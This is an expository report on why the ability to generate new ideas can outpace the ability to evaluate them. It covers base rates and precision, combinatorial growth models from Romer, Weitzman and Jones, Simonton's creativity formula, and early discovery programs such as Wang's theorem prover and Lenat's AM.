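# Why the search for new ideas can outrun the ability to judge them

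## Generating candidates and judging them

Whether a person or a computer is searching for new ideas, it has to produce candidates and then tell the good ones from the bad. Most new ideas combine older ones, so a computer can do much of the producing mechanically. Suppose a program takes a minute to list a thousand untried combinations of known battery materials, and three of them would make a better battery. Someone then has to find out which three they are.

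If a laboratory needs a week to build and test each battery, and tests them one at a time, it will take about nineteen years to get through the list, even if a program writes the list in six seconds. A program that lists ten thousand combinations gives the laboratory more good ones to find, but also nearly ten thousand bad ones to rule out. This imbalance is old, but it has become a practical problem because language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) now write ideas, code and proofs on request for very little money.

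### Terms

Each item on the list is a *candidate*, which is a proposed idea, answer, proof or design that may or may not turn out to be good. A *generator* produces candidates, and can be a person, a simple program or a language model. An *evaluator* accepts, rejects or scores them. Research papers often call it a verifier, a judge or a filter. *Search power* is how many candidates a system can produce and how well it targets them. *Evaluation capacity* is how many candidates a system can judge in a given time and how accurately it judges them.

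The *base rate*, p, is the share of good candidates among all those produced, so in the battery example p = 3/1000 = 0.003. Suppose a chemist skims the list and marks 52 combinations as promising, including two of the three good ones. The chemist's *true positive rate*, the share of good candidates accepted, is 2/3. The *false positive rate*, the share of bad candidates accepted, is 50 out of 997, or about 5%. *Precision*, the share of accepted candidates that are good, is 2 out of 52, or about 4%. Almost all the accepted candidates are therefore bad, even though the chemist rejected about 95% of the bad ones.

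*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of N candidates is good, whether or not anyone can find it. If each candidate independently has a 0.003 chance of being good, a list of a hundred has about 26% coverage and a list of a thousand about 95%. Coverage depends only on the generator and the length of the list, so it can increase without bringing anyone closer to a better battery.

Many evaluators give scores instead of a yes or no. *Best-of-N* means producing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. That score is usually a *proxy score*, a measurable number that stands in for the value actually wanted. For example, a battery might be scored on the charge it holds on its first day when the buyer cares about its tenth year. When one language model both generates and judges candidates, the *generation-verification gap* is how much its outputs improve, on average, after it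 filters them by its own judgment or gives more weight to the ones it rates highly. A *proof checker* is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a mathematical proof only if every logical step follows.

### Where the distinction comes from

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known early account in his lecture *L'Invention Mathématique*, which became a chapter of *Science and Method* (1908). He argued that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but most of them are of no interest: "Invention is discernment, choice." A lifetime would be too short to examine them all, and he thought the barren ones never come to mind. He compared the conscious mind to an examiner who meets only the students who have passed an earlier exam.

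Poincaré guessed that this earlier exam happens unconsciously, and that a sense of mathematical beauty acts as the sieve. One of his ideas came to him with complete certainty as he stepped onto an omnibus, and he checked it only when he got home. He insisted on that later check because he sometimes felt certain of ideas that were false. Nearly all of those ideas would have been elegant had they been true. This evidence rests on one man's memories, but it suggests that a quick evaluator's errors need not be random and can cluster where the proxy score, in this case elegance, is high.

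The American psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea to knowledge in general in a 1960 paper on "blind variation and selective retention". Simonton (2022) explains in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that a variation is blind when whoever produces it does not know well enough beforehand whether it will work, and so has to find out. Campbell never required variations to be random, but the two words are often confused, and Simonton, for decades the theory's main advocate among psychologists, admits to having wrongly equated them himself. Campbell did not borrow the scheme from Darwin, whom the paper does not cite; the philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar account of invention in 1855, before *On the Origin of Species*. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* summarizes Campbell as claiming that all problem solving and all scientific and cultural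 progress can be traced back to blind variation and selection.

Gabora (2013) objects that people do not work this way. When a painter makes a series of sketches, each sketch changes the criteria for judging the next, so the sketches never form a batch from which to select the fittest. This seems right about Picasso's preparations for *Guernica*, the case under dispute, and it is a good reason not to treat generating and judging as the work of separate parts of the mind. The objection applies much less to the battery program, which finishes its list before the lab work begins.

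Early AI researchers arrived at the same division from the engineering side and called it "generate and test". Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey finished in 1960, pointed out that anyone who can check a proposed solution can in principle solve the problem by checking every possible answer, but that for any interesting problem this takes far too long. Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined stating a problem as specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones. They used this definition to answer Plato's puzzle about how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. Their answer was that a person can know how to recognize a thing without knowing how to make it. Every chess player recognizes checkmate, but nobody had a generator that produced only winning moves, so players and programs generated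 plausible moves and judged them by approximate and often mistaken measures.

Newell and Simon also showed that knowledge used in the test can be built into the generator instead. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a crude generator proposes numbers for X, and the test substitutes each one into the equation. A better generator subtracts CX from both sides, then B, then divides by A − C. Each step preserves the solution, so its first proposal is correct and the test has no wrong numbers to reject. The definition of search power includes aim as well as volume because a well-aimed generator raises the base rate and leaves the evaluator less to do.

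### Correct, new, worth having

"Good" has so far covered three separate questions: whether a candidate is correct (the proof holds or the battery works), whether it is new, and whether it is worth having. Psychologists and patent offices make similar distinctions. Simonton notes that the philosopher Margaret Boden's criteria for creativity (novel, valuable, surprising) match the US Patent Office's (new, useful, nonobvious), and his own formula combines originality, utility and surprise.

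Newness is hard to judge because it depends on what an idea is compared with. An idea that is new to its inventor may already be familiar to everyone else. Even a full comparison with the published literature cannot detect repetition among the new ideas themselves if each is scored separately. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a thousand ideas may each score as new and still turn out to be variations on a handful of templates when someone reads them together.

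Work from 1958 clearly shows that a result can be correct without being worth finding. That summer, the logician Hao Wang wrote three programs for an IBM 704 computer, which he described in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*. One could correctly decide whether any statement of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then") is a theorem, meaning that it is true whether its component statements are true or false. It proved about 220 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic, in under three minutes of computing time. Wang then asked whether a machine could also choose which theorems to prove.

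The second program formed all 651 formulas of exactly six symbols that use at most three letters. It joined them in pairs to make longer statements, tested these, and kept the theorems. Wang gave it a few rules to weed out trivial ones, such as ignoring formulas that differ only in the names of their letters. In an hour the program formed and tested about 14,000 statements and stored about 1,000 theorems. A full run would have taken some 40 hours and covered about half a million statements, roughly 36,000 of them theorems. After a few hours the printout was so long that Wang did not try to analyze it.

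Every statement on that printout was true. The program identified theorems with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, and it judged statements as fast as it generated them. It failed because its rules for triviality were too crude. For instance, they did not exclude a theorem that merely repeats another with one part swapped for an equivalent. The way the program built its statements made the problem worse. Each joined pair amounted to an "either … or" claim, and such claims are easily true. Wang estimated that about one in ten would be a theorem, whereas the rate is one in 256 for a statement on three letters picked at random. Because the program generated true statements so easily, it produced far too many that nobody wanted.

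### Four kinds of evaluator

The most direct way to judge a candidate is to try it, by building the battery, running the code or giving the drug to patients. A trial measures how the candidate performs, at least under the conditions tried, but it is usually the slowest and most expensive option. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that the cost of one more hypothesis will approach zero while the cost of physical testing stays about the same, unless someone invests heavily in laboratories. Automating ideas would then only move the bottleneck to the laboratory. Some trials are fast, though, and a program that runs in a second can be tried a million times at little expense.

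A formal check applies fixed rules to a candidate written in an exact language, as Wang's program did and proof checkers do. Such a check can be fast and free of error, but someone has to translate the candidate into that language first, and the check tests only correctness.

A learned prediction uses experience with earlier cases to estimate how a trial would turn out. Poincaré's sense of elegance and a chess program's score for a position are both examples. Minsky explained that every searcher needs such predictions, because a judgment about whether to try a method cannot wait for the result of trying it. Searchers have to replace the ideal criterion with practical approximations and accept some risk of error. Most proxy scores originate as such approximations. Researchers now often use language models as judges, which are also learned predictors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert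 Review* (2026) warns that these models' judgments cannot reliably establish whether a scientific result is valid.

Human opinion overlaps with learned prediction, since an expert's verdict is often a forecast. It is a separate category because sometimes no later trial could correct it. For example, whether a theorem is interesting depends on what interests mathematicians. Human opinion is therefore hard to replace for judging worth, but qualified people have limited time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes candidates arriving faster than experts can review them, in fields where valid solutions are rare and wrongly rejecting one may mean losing an important discovery.

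### The claim to be tested

All this suggests that search power can grow without the ability to evaluate growing with it, and that the quality of what people keep then depends on the evaluator.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that such uneven growth is already under way in science. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, but even with a better method of checking, someone has to check each paper separately. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of AI tools for every stage of research, reports a similar pattern, including code that runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm. But generators also produce papers one at a time, so the asymmetry has to come from the effort each check takes, which varies enormously between fields and, as Wang's program shows,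 can be close to nothing.

In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) directly challenge the idea that quality depends on the evaluator. They had a very small language model propose twenty rules for scheduling factory jobs, drew twenty more at random for comparison, and passed both sets through a weak, a standard and a strict filter. From the rules that survived each filter, a program picked the one that scored best on a training problem and measured it once on a fresh problem. They did this a hundred times for scheduling and a hundred times for rules that divide computing tasks between vehicles and roadside units. Before collecting the data, they predicted that the model's advantage over random rules would grow as the filter became stricter. The advantage showed no reliable change in scheduling and shrank from about 0.10 to 0.06 in the vehicle task.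 Merging the model's rules with the random ones improved the scheduling result by 1.52 units, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

The experiment is less damaging to the thesis than its title suggests. The strict filter was not much stricter than the weak one, rejecting 36% of a set of test rules in the vehicle task against 35%. Chen and colleagues also used the same training score to make the final choice at every level of strictness, so the part of the evaluator that did most of the selecting never changed. But their results do show that judgment becomes the limit only once the pool contains something worth finding. In roughly half of the pairs, the best random rule beat the best rule from the model, and no filter can pick out a rule that the generator never proposed. How soon the pool contains a good rule depends on how many combinations there are to search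 and how rare the good ones are.

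## How the number of possible combinations grows

Suppose a researcher wants to combine concepts from a list of 1,000. There are 1,000 choices for the first concept and 999 for the second, but "battery and sponge" is the same pair as "sponge and battery", so the number of pairs is 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500. More generally, the number of ways to choose k items out of n is

n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1) ÷ (k × (k − 1) × … × 1)

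The division removes duplicates that differ only in order. For 1,000 concepts, the formula gives 166,167,000 triples and about 41 billion quadruples. A computer can list all the triples in seconds, but testing them at one a minute, day and night, would take about 316 years.

The number grows much faster if a combination can be of any size. Each item is then either in or out, so n items have 2ⁿ subsets (counting the empty one and the single items). Every additional item doubles the total, whereas doubling the whole list only multiplies the pairs by about four and the triples by about eight. Twenty items have about a million subsets, and thirty have about a billion. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on innovation in the very long run, calculates that 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰.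 No computer could list that many, so generating all the candidates is as hopeless as judging them. The gap between generating and judging is widest for lists like the 166 million triples, which a computer can generate in full but a laboratory could never finish testing.

### Romer's chemistry set

The economist Paul Romer used this arithmetic to argue that the world is nowhere near running out of ideas. In 1993 he observed that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set can make more distinct combinations than there are atoms in the universe. If each chemical is either included or left out, this takes a set of 266 chemicals. If each can be used in ten possible amounts, 80 chemicals allow 10⁸⁰ recipes, which is about the number of atoms. In an interview with PBS, he compared the possible mixtures of 100 chemical elements with the number of seconds since the Big Bang, though 59 elements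 are enough for the mixtures to outnumber the seconds.

In *Compound Rates of Growth*, an Econlib article, Romer estimates how many recipes combine four elements out of a hundred in simple proportions such as 6 : 2 : 1 : 7. He gets 330 billion, which would take nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. The figure is too high, because he counts each set of four elements 24 times, once for each possible order. Without the duplicates there are about 13.5 billion recipes, which would take 37,000 years. This hardly affects his argument, since he also leaves out temperature, pressure and all mixtures of five or more elements. Chemists who tested mixtures this way did find valuable ones, including a compound of copper, yttrium, barium and oxygen that superconducts at far higher temperatures than anyone had thought possible.

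However, we can't tell from the number of possible combinations what share of them are useful. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, repeats a story that when Romer presented these calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

### Weitzman's model of recombinant growth

Martin Weitzman, another economist, built a growth model in which both the number of combinations and the cost of trying them matter. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), he compares invention to an agricultural station crossing existing plant varieties to get better ones. An inventor pairs two existing ideas and spends money on research and development (R&D) to find out whether the pair works. If it does, the result can be paired with other ideas. Weitzman's example is Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament of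 a light bulb. Once the bulb existed, other inventors could use it in desk lamps and headlights.

Clancy illustrates the model with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of all pairs work. The 4,950 possible pairs yield 49 new ideas, rounding down, for a total of 149. Those 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and the 1% of new pairs that work bring the total to 210. The table continues the calculation.

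| Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 149 | 6,076 | 61 |
| 210 | 10,919 | 109 |
| 319 | 28,776 | 288 |
| 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 |
| 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 16,950 |
| 18,889 | 176,508,825 | 1,765,088 |

In the first round the stock grows by half, and in the last it grows more than ninetyfold. Each new idea can pair with all n existing ones, so it leads to about p × n further ideas, where p is the base rate. Growth accelerates once p × n exceeds one. At a base rate of 0.1%, a stock of 100 ideas would produce five more, then perhaps one, and then stop, although a stock of 1,000 would still grow explosively. This may be why a long period of slow progress can precede a sudden acceleration. Clancy describes a related model by Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman in which random tinkering produces the same pattern. They offer it as a possible explanation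 for the industrial revolution. The similar pattern is weak evidence, though, since many other processes also start slowly and then speed up.

Economic growth per person in rich countries has been fairly steady for a century, so something must limit the explosion in combinations. Weitzman argues that it is the cost of R&D. Clancy supposes that it costs $1 million to combine two ideas and see whether they work. Spending the entire US output of 2020, $21 trillion, would then test 21 million pairs a year. That is easily enough for every row of the table except the last, which would take more than eight years. The next round would have about 1.6 trillion pairs and take some 76,000 years.

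From then on, the number of new ideas per year is 1% of the pairs the budget covers, no matter how many more remain untested. If ideas raise income and society reinvests a steady share of it in R&D, the result is steady exponential growth. Weitzman therefore concludes that the ultimate limit to growth lies less in generating new ideas than in turning the many potential ones into usable form.

"Processing" covers more than judging, however. Most of Edison's effort on the filament went into finding out which material worked, but a company can be quite sure that a design will work and still need a fortune to build it. Weitzman's argument therefore supports a limit on evaluation only to the extent that R&D money goes into finding out what works. His argument also depends on how the base rate of good pairs changes as ideas become more complicated. Growth can stop altogether if good pairs get rarer,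 or accelerate without limit if they become easier to find.

### Jones and the best recipe

The table counts useful ideas but doesn't measure how good each one is. The light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle, not because it gave people a second source of light. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a study of where human limits slow down AI-assisted innovation, likewise describes companies' goal in generating ideas as finding the very best ones rather than a large pool of fairly good ones.

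In Jones's model, the economy has a cookbook of K recipes and uses only the best one. Each recipe's productivity is an independent random draw from a fixed distribution. Whatever that distribution is, a new recipe has about a 1/K chance of beating the best of the existing K, just as the next day has about a 1/K chance of setting a temperature record after K days of measurements.

That level depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how quickly very high values become rare. For the exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ. Setting this equal to 1/K gives x = log K (the natural logarithm), so multiplying K by a thousand always adds about 6.9 to x. The next table applies the rule to a few distributions.

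| Distribution of quality | Best of a million | Best of a billion | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.3 times |
| Exponential | 13.8 | 20.7 | 1.5 times |
| Lognormal | 116 | 403 | 3.5 times |
| Pareto (chance of exceeding x is 1/x²) | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32 times |

The normal and exponential distributions have thin tails, so a thousand times as much searching improves the best find by half at most. Samuel Kortum had earlier obtained steady growth by assuming a Pareto distribution, which has a thick tail. Jones shows that thin tails can also produce steady exponential growth if K, the number of recipes, grows combinatorially, because the added recipes offset the growing difficulty of beating the best one so far. With N ingredients there are K = 2ᴺ recipes, so log K is proportional to N. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the best recipe also improves by 2%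 a year under the exponential distribution, or by 1% under the normal.

But K counts only the recipes that researchers have already evaluated. Suppose they can evaluate at most a million a year. After one year they have the best of a million, and after a thousand years they have the best of a billion, which under the normal distribution is about 1.3 times as good. Discovering more ingredients in the meantime makes no difference unless the new ones help researchers pick better recipes to evaluate. Even if evaluation capacity grows exponentially, the best recipe under an exponential distribution improves only by a constant amount each year, so the percentage rate of growth falls toward zero. This result is harsher than Weitzman's because in Jones's model each new record makes the next one less likely, whereas Weitzman assumes that a fixed share of pairs succeed and so gets steady growth from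 limited resources.

Jones asks whether researchers can evaluate so many recipes, and gives several reasons to think they can. One is that the data fit. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of record-setting ideas, and US inventors did receive about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the figure was 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase, but a separate count of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, also rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. These counts are decent evidence that the number of valuable ideas is growing and that each is a small improvement, but much weaker evidence that anyone has evaluated 2ᴺ recipes, because patents record only what inventors chose to pursue.

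His other main reason is that bad recipes take almost no time to reject. Nobody has to cook chicken ice cream to know it is a bad idea, and chess grandmasters often find the move a computer prefers despite the enormous number of possible lines of play. Only the truly new ideas take serious work, and in the model their number per researcher can stay constant. This is plausible for cooking and chess, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that recipes are independent draws. If they were, cooks could not use their experience with chicken soup and vanilla ice cream to judge a mixture of the two. They can reject it at a glance because flavors follow patterns, and it is an open question how far such patterns extend in other fields. Jones mentions correlation between similar recipes as a topic for future work.

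### AI as better prediction

If the limit is how well people can tell promising combinations from hopeless ones, better machine predictions could raise it. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) built a growth model around this possibility. One of their examples is Atomwise, a company whose software predicts which molecules might make good drugs.

In the model the world has a stock of knowledge A, of which one researcher can reach only M ideas. M equals A raised to a power φ between 0 and 1, so the share within reach shrinks as knowledge accumulates. M ideas have Z = 2ᴹ combinations, and the researcher's discoveries in each period are proportional to

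(Zᶿ − 1) ÷ θ

Here θ measures how much a researcher gains from a larger space. Once Z is large, 1% more combinations lead to about θ% more discoveries. As θ approaches zero, the expression turns into the logarithm of Z, which is proportional to M.

Small differences in θ have enormous effects. If a researcher goes from 100 accessible ideas to 200, discoveries double when θ is zero but increase about a thousandfold when θ is 0.1. Better prediction raises θ, so it could cause explosive growth, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls toward zero as knowledge grows, because the space eventually becomes too complex for any method of discovery. Growth then speeds up for a while before returning to its old long-run rate, leaving people with more knowledge than they would have had otherwise. If θ instead settles at any positive value, growth eventually accelerates without limit.

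The conclusion that AI provides only a temporary boost follows from an assumption that the three economists find attractive partly because it keeps the growth rate finite. The assumption may well be right, but the model cannot establish that it is. In this model, tools that only help researchers find existing knowledge do more for growth in the long run, because they raise φ and therefore the permanent growth rate.

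The equation also has no separate step for testing whether combinations lead to discoveries. Later papers by the same economists add one. In *Superhuman Science* (2022), Agrawal and colleagues describe innovation as a costly search in several stages, and find that better prediction can either raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. A chemist with better predictions needs fewer tests for each success, but may also decide to test projects that used to look hopeless. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024) identifies conditions under which AI predictions make success likelier and searches shorter, but warns that these gains may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity. Their most recent paper, *AI in Science* (2026), predicts that returns will differ between fields such as biology, which has plenty of data, and physics,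 where anomalies are scarce.

### Nobody searches blindly

People never work through every combination, and Ventura and Brown (2024), in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, use the same arithmetic to show that they couldn't. They measure density, the share of all possible items that are good, which is also the rate at which a completely blind generator would produce good items. Three random letters form an English word 7.6% of the time (1,340 of the 17,576 possible strings), so blind search works well there. For Borges's Library of Babel, an imaginary library of every possible 410-page book, they estimate that the share of books containing only real English words is one in a number with about 656,000 digits. People do write books, so they must not be picking at random from all possible texts.

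Ventura and Brown conclude that creative people and programs should search for short programs that produce good works, instead of searching the works directly. But this is still a search, and someone has to recognize a good program. The density argument rules out blind search, but it doesn't show that aimed search is easy.

Better building blocks help narrow a search. A writer, for example, chooses words rather than letters. There are about 10¹⁴¹ ways to fill twenty five-letter slots with letters, but only about 10⁸² ways to fill them with the 12,972 five-letter words that Ventura and Brown count. Choosing words thus eliminates all but about one in 10⁵⁹ of the candidates, but still leaves more candidates than there are atoms in the universe.

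Knowledge can further reduce the number of combinations to judge, and how much it helps depends on how many parts a good idea has. Suppose an expert can reject 99.99% of the 166 million triples at sight. Judging the remaining 16,617 at one a minute would take less than twelve days. If combinations can be of any size, though, adding fourteen concepts to the list multiplies their number by 16,384, which more than cancels the expert's 10,000-fold reduction.

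A far more powerful method is to judge parts separately. Twenty yes-or-no design choices allow 1,048,576 designs, but if an engineer can separately test two halves of ten choices each, 2,048 tests are enough. Edison did something similar when he varied the filament and kept the rest of the lamp the same. The method fails when a design's value lies in how its parts interact. *Scanvas* (2026), which describes a system for combining design ideas, explains that existing tools reduce the number of pairs by looking for relevance to the problem or unusual distance in meaning. These tools mostly take ideas as they currently stand, so filtering too early would discard a pair that could become a strong combination only after someone developed one of the ideas differently.

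Even with good building blocks and a lot of knowledge, drug companies can have many molecules to test. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) divided anti-allergic drugs into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of known groups, and only 13% introduced a new group. Chemists know these groups well, and Teng cites evidence that firms with deeper knowledge of a field are better at screening out false leads. Even so, companies may test up to millions of molecules in the discovery stage, and only a few advance beyond it.

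Patents provide similar evidence. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues compared the number of combinations of technology codes on US patents with the number possible. Inventors have used only a tiny fraction, and the gap has widened even though new codes now appear more slowly. Most of the unused combinations may be worthless, and a count of patents cannot distinguish those from useful ones that nobody has tried.

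The knowledge that lets people skip most combinations comes largely from earlier trials. New fields have had few trials, so people working in them have very little knowledge to help them decide what to test first.

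## Rating a combination of concepts before trying it

Anyone who rates an untried combination has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the value of its parts, how well they fit together and how similar combinations turned out. All of this evidence can mislead, and it helps least when the combination is unlike anything people have tried.

### Simonton's formula

Simonton, in *Scientific Creativity*, builds this difficulty into a definition. He scores the creativity of an idea by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

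c = (1 − r) × u × (1 − v)

Here r is the idea's initial probability, which is 1 if it comes to mind at once and 0 if it does not come up in the first session of work on the problem. (Simonton calls it p, but p already stands for the base rate.) The idea's final usefulness is u, and v is how much of that usefulness the person knew beforehand. If a solution must meet five requirements and the person already knows it meets two, v is about 0.4. The three factors therefore measure originality, utility and surprise.

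An idea with r = 0.5, u = 0.8 and v = 0.2 scores 0.32. A less obvious idea (r = 0.2) that is just as useful gets the same score if the person already half knew its usefulness (v = 0.5). Because the formula multiplies three factors, a zero on any of them makes the score zero. A bank safe made of soap suds is original but useless, so it scores 0, whereas averaging the factors would give it 0.30. Multiplication also makes high scores rare. If the factors were independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, their average would be above 0.5 for half of all ideas, but their product would be above 0.5 for only about 3%.

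Many psychologists define creativity by originality and usefulness alone. Simonton objects that a very useful idea should come to mind quickly unless the person doesn't know it is useful. Someone who knew an idea was useful and still ignored it would be irrational, but without v, which measures that prior knowledge, the formula would give that person the highest possible score for creativity.

So among equally useful and equally original ideas, the most creative is the one a judge would rate lowest beforehand. Suppose a judge knows that the average idea has a usefulness of 0.01, and estimates each new idea's usefulness as v × u + (1 − v) × 0.01. Two ideas will both turn out perfect (u = 1), and neither was likely to come to mind (r = 0). If v is 0.9 for the first idea, the judge estimates its usefulness at 0.901, and its creativity is 0.1. If v is 0.1 for the second, the estimate is 0.109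 and its creativity is 0.9. At v = 0 the estimate falls to 0.01, the same as for a worthless idea the judge knows nothing about.

This result is largely true by definition, and Simonton presents the formula as an educated guess. It also matters less to someone who wants a good battery than to someone who wants a creative one, because the first person cares only about u and should start with whatever experts already expect to work. Prior judgment also helps people reject ideas. Scientists don't waste time on assumptions that violate the laws of thermodynamics, because they know these will fail. Because v describes what a particular person knows, a second evaluator with different knowledge can sometimes rate an idea that the first cannot. For example, an idea that a chemist cannot assess may be routine to an engineer.

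### How people make sense of a new combination

Psychologists have studied a simpler kind of advance judgment, which is how people interpret two nouns they have never seen together. Fintan Costello and Mark Keane, in *Efficient Creativity* (2000), explain it with three constraints. A good interpretation is *diagnostic*, meaning that it uses properties typical of each concept and rare elsewhere. It is *plausible* if its parts go together in ways that fit past experience, and *informative* if it adds something to what the nouns convey separately. The table applies these constraints to a few readings of "cactus fish".

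| Reading of "cactus fish" | Diagnostic | Plausible | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fish with spines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A green fish | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fish that grows in desert sand | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fish that lives in water | No | Yes | No |

Most people would choose the first reading. Spines distinguish a cactus from most other plants, while greenness does not, and some real fish have spines. Costello and Keane wrote a program that builds and scores interpretations this way, and its results broadly agreed with people's answers.

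The constraints come from a theory of communication in which a listener assumes that the speaker chose both words for a reason, and looks for the meaning that best explains the choice. The score therefore measures how easy a combination is to understand, and not, for example, whether a spiny fish would be good to eat. The plausibility constraint also lowers the score of combinations that are unlike anything in past experience, which are the ones with a low v in Simonton's formula.

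The linguist Gilles Fauconnier and the cognitive scientist Mark Turner developed a broader account, best known from *The Way We Think* (2002). They describe how people merge selected parts of familiar ideas into a "blend" with a logic of its own. The computer desktop, for instance, blends office work with computer commands. Fauconnier and Turner propose that a good blend should work as a single scene, keep the important relations from the original ideas, and stay connected to those ideas. Every element should have a point, and someone who sees only the blend should be able to work out what went into it.

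One example is the trash can on early Macintosh computers. Dragging a document to the trash marked it for deletion, but dragging a floppy disk there ejected it with its files intact. This second use broke the link between trash and throwing things away, and it confused people. But the desktop as a whole was a great success. The principles for judging a blend often conflict and have no fixed weights, so two people can apply them to the same blend and reach different verdicts. The principles explain known failures well, but picking the next successful blend from a long list is much harder.

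### Impact and feasibility

In *The Importance of Separating Appropriateness into Impact and Feasibility*, Chan and Schunn (2023) argue that usefulness, which this report has so far treated as a single quantity, combines two judgments: how much an idea would help if it worked, and how easily someone could carry it out. They collected 318 proposals from OpenIDEO, a website where people suggest solutions to social problems, and recruited at least six experts for each of five problems. The experts rated every proposal for novelty, impact and feasibility on a scale from 1 to 6. They spent an average of four minutes on each proposal, or about 130 hours altogether.

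The correlation between impact and feasibility was 0.29, so either rating accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. In the challenge on accessible voting, a long-term project to design an ideal polling place scored 4.3 for impact and 2.2 for feasibility. A suggestion that children go with their parents to the polls scored 2.3 for impact and 4.0 for feasibility. Their averages are almost the same, but the first proposal might be worth developing until it becomes practical, while making the second easier to carry out would achieve little.

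Chan and Schunn also used a statistical model of word use to measure how far the sources people cited as inspiration were from each other and from the problem. Among the 200 proposals that cited at least two sources, those whose sources were further from each other tended to get lower ratings for feasibility, but not reliably lower ones for impact. Proposals whose sources were further from the problem tended to get lower ratings for impact, with no reliable change in feasibility. Neither distance reliably predicted novelty. These results weaken the case for design tools that select pairs of ideas by their distance in meaning.

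The experts were told to ignore feasibility when they rated impact, which may have made the two look more separate than they otherwise would. The ratings are also forecasts rather than results. Still, the voting examples make a good case for keeping two scores, because an average doesn't show whether a proposal lacks impact or feasibility.

### AM's interestingness ratings

In 1975 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called AM that had to express such judgments as numbers. Its task was to develop interesting mathematical concepts, with no particular problem to solve. AM began with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and union, but no numbers and no notion of proof (Lenat 1976, *AM*). It stored each concept as a form with about 25 blanks, including its definition, examples, more general versions and "worth". About 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, specified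 how to fill in the blanks, how to make new concepts out of old ones and what to work on next.

AM started with about two thousand blanks, and each new concept added more. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* explains that AM chose among them by keeping an agenda of possible tasks, rating each one by the number and strength of the reasons for it, and always taking the highest-rated task. The rating also determined how much computing time a task got, so a task rated 350 might get 35 seconds.

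AM once compared 242 random pairs of lists and found only two that were equal. One of its rules was to propose a looser version of any test that succeeds so rarely. The rule's formula for rating this task divided failures by successes, which gave 240 ÷ 2 = 120, and AM placed the task on its agenda between others rated 128 and 104. When AM ran the task, it led to the concept of two lists having the same length, a first step toward numbers.

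Another rule was to look for inputs that give extreme results. Applied to the divisors of a number, it picked out numbers with very few of them. AM found no number without divisors and only one number, 1, with a single divisor, so it lowered the worth of both categories. Numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes. All the numbers AM found with three divisors, such as 49, were squares of primes. AM raised the worth of both concepts because of this unexpected connection.

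These ratings were only partly judgments in advance. AM had to rate a task before doing it, but it could then revise a concept's worth after working out a few dozen examples, which took seconds. Most fields have no such quick trial between the first guess and the full test.

In its best run, AM carried out about 200 tasks in roughly an hour of computing time. It reached multiplication by several routes. It also conjectured that every number has only one factorization into primes and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. On its own it found nothing new to mathematicians. Lenat estimated that the run produced 25 winning concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losing ones. A year later he was harsher, counting half the new concepts as losers and half of the rest as only marginal.

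AM also missed concepts that mathematicians consider essential, including remainders and the greatest common divisor. Lenat notes that its rules could have produced both, but the paths to them were never rated highly enough to be tried. He could identify these omissions only because he already knew number theory. In a new field, nobody would have known what was missing. Adjusting the numbers more finely may not have helped much, since Lenat found that AM tolerated many kinds of "de-tuning".

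### Why AM ran dry

The longer AM ran, the fewer good concepts it found. Lenat first blamed its rules. When AM reached pairs of primes that differ by two, it still relied on rules he had written for sets. One rated the union of two sets as interesting if the union had properties that neither set had. Applied to primes that add up to another prime, the rule meant looking for properties of the sum that the two smaller primes lacked. That search was hopeless because the rule included nothing about numbers. On this account, AM needed to find new rules for each field it entered.

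A few years later, Lenat offered a different explanation in *EURISKO*. He argued that AM had really been exploring small programs in LISP, the programming language he had used to write it. AM stored each concept's definition as LISP code and made new concepts by altering that code. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. LISP has close ties to mathematics, so many useful mathematical concepts have very short definitions in it, and a small random change often turns one of them into another.

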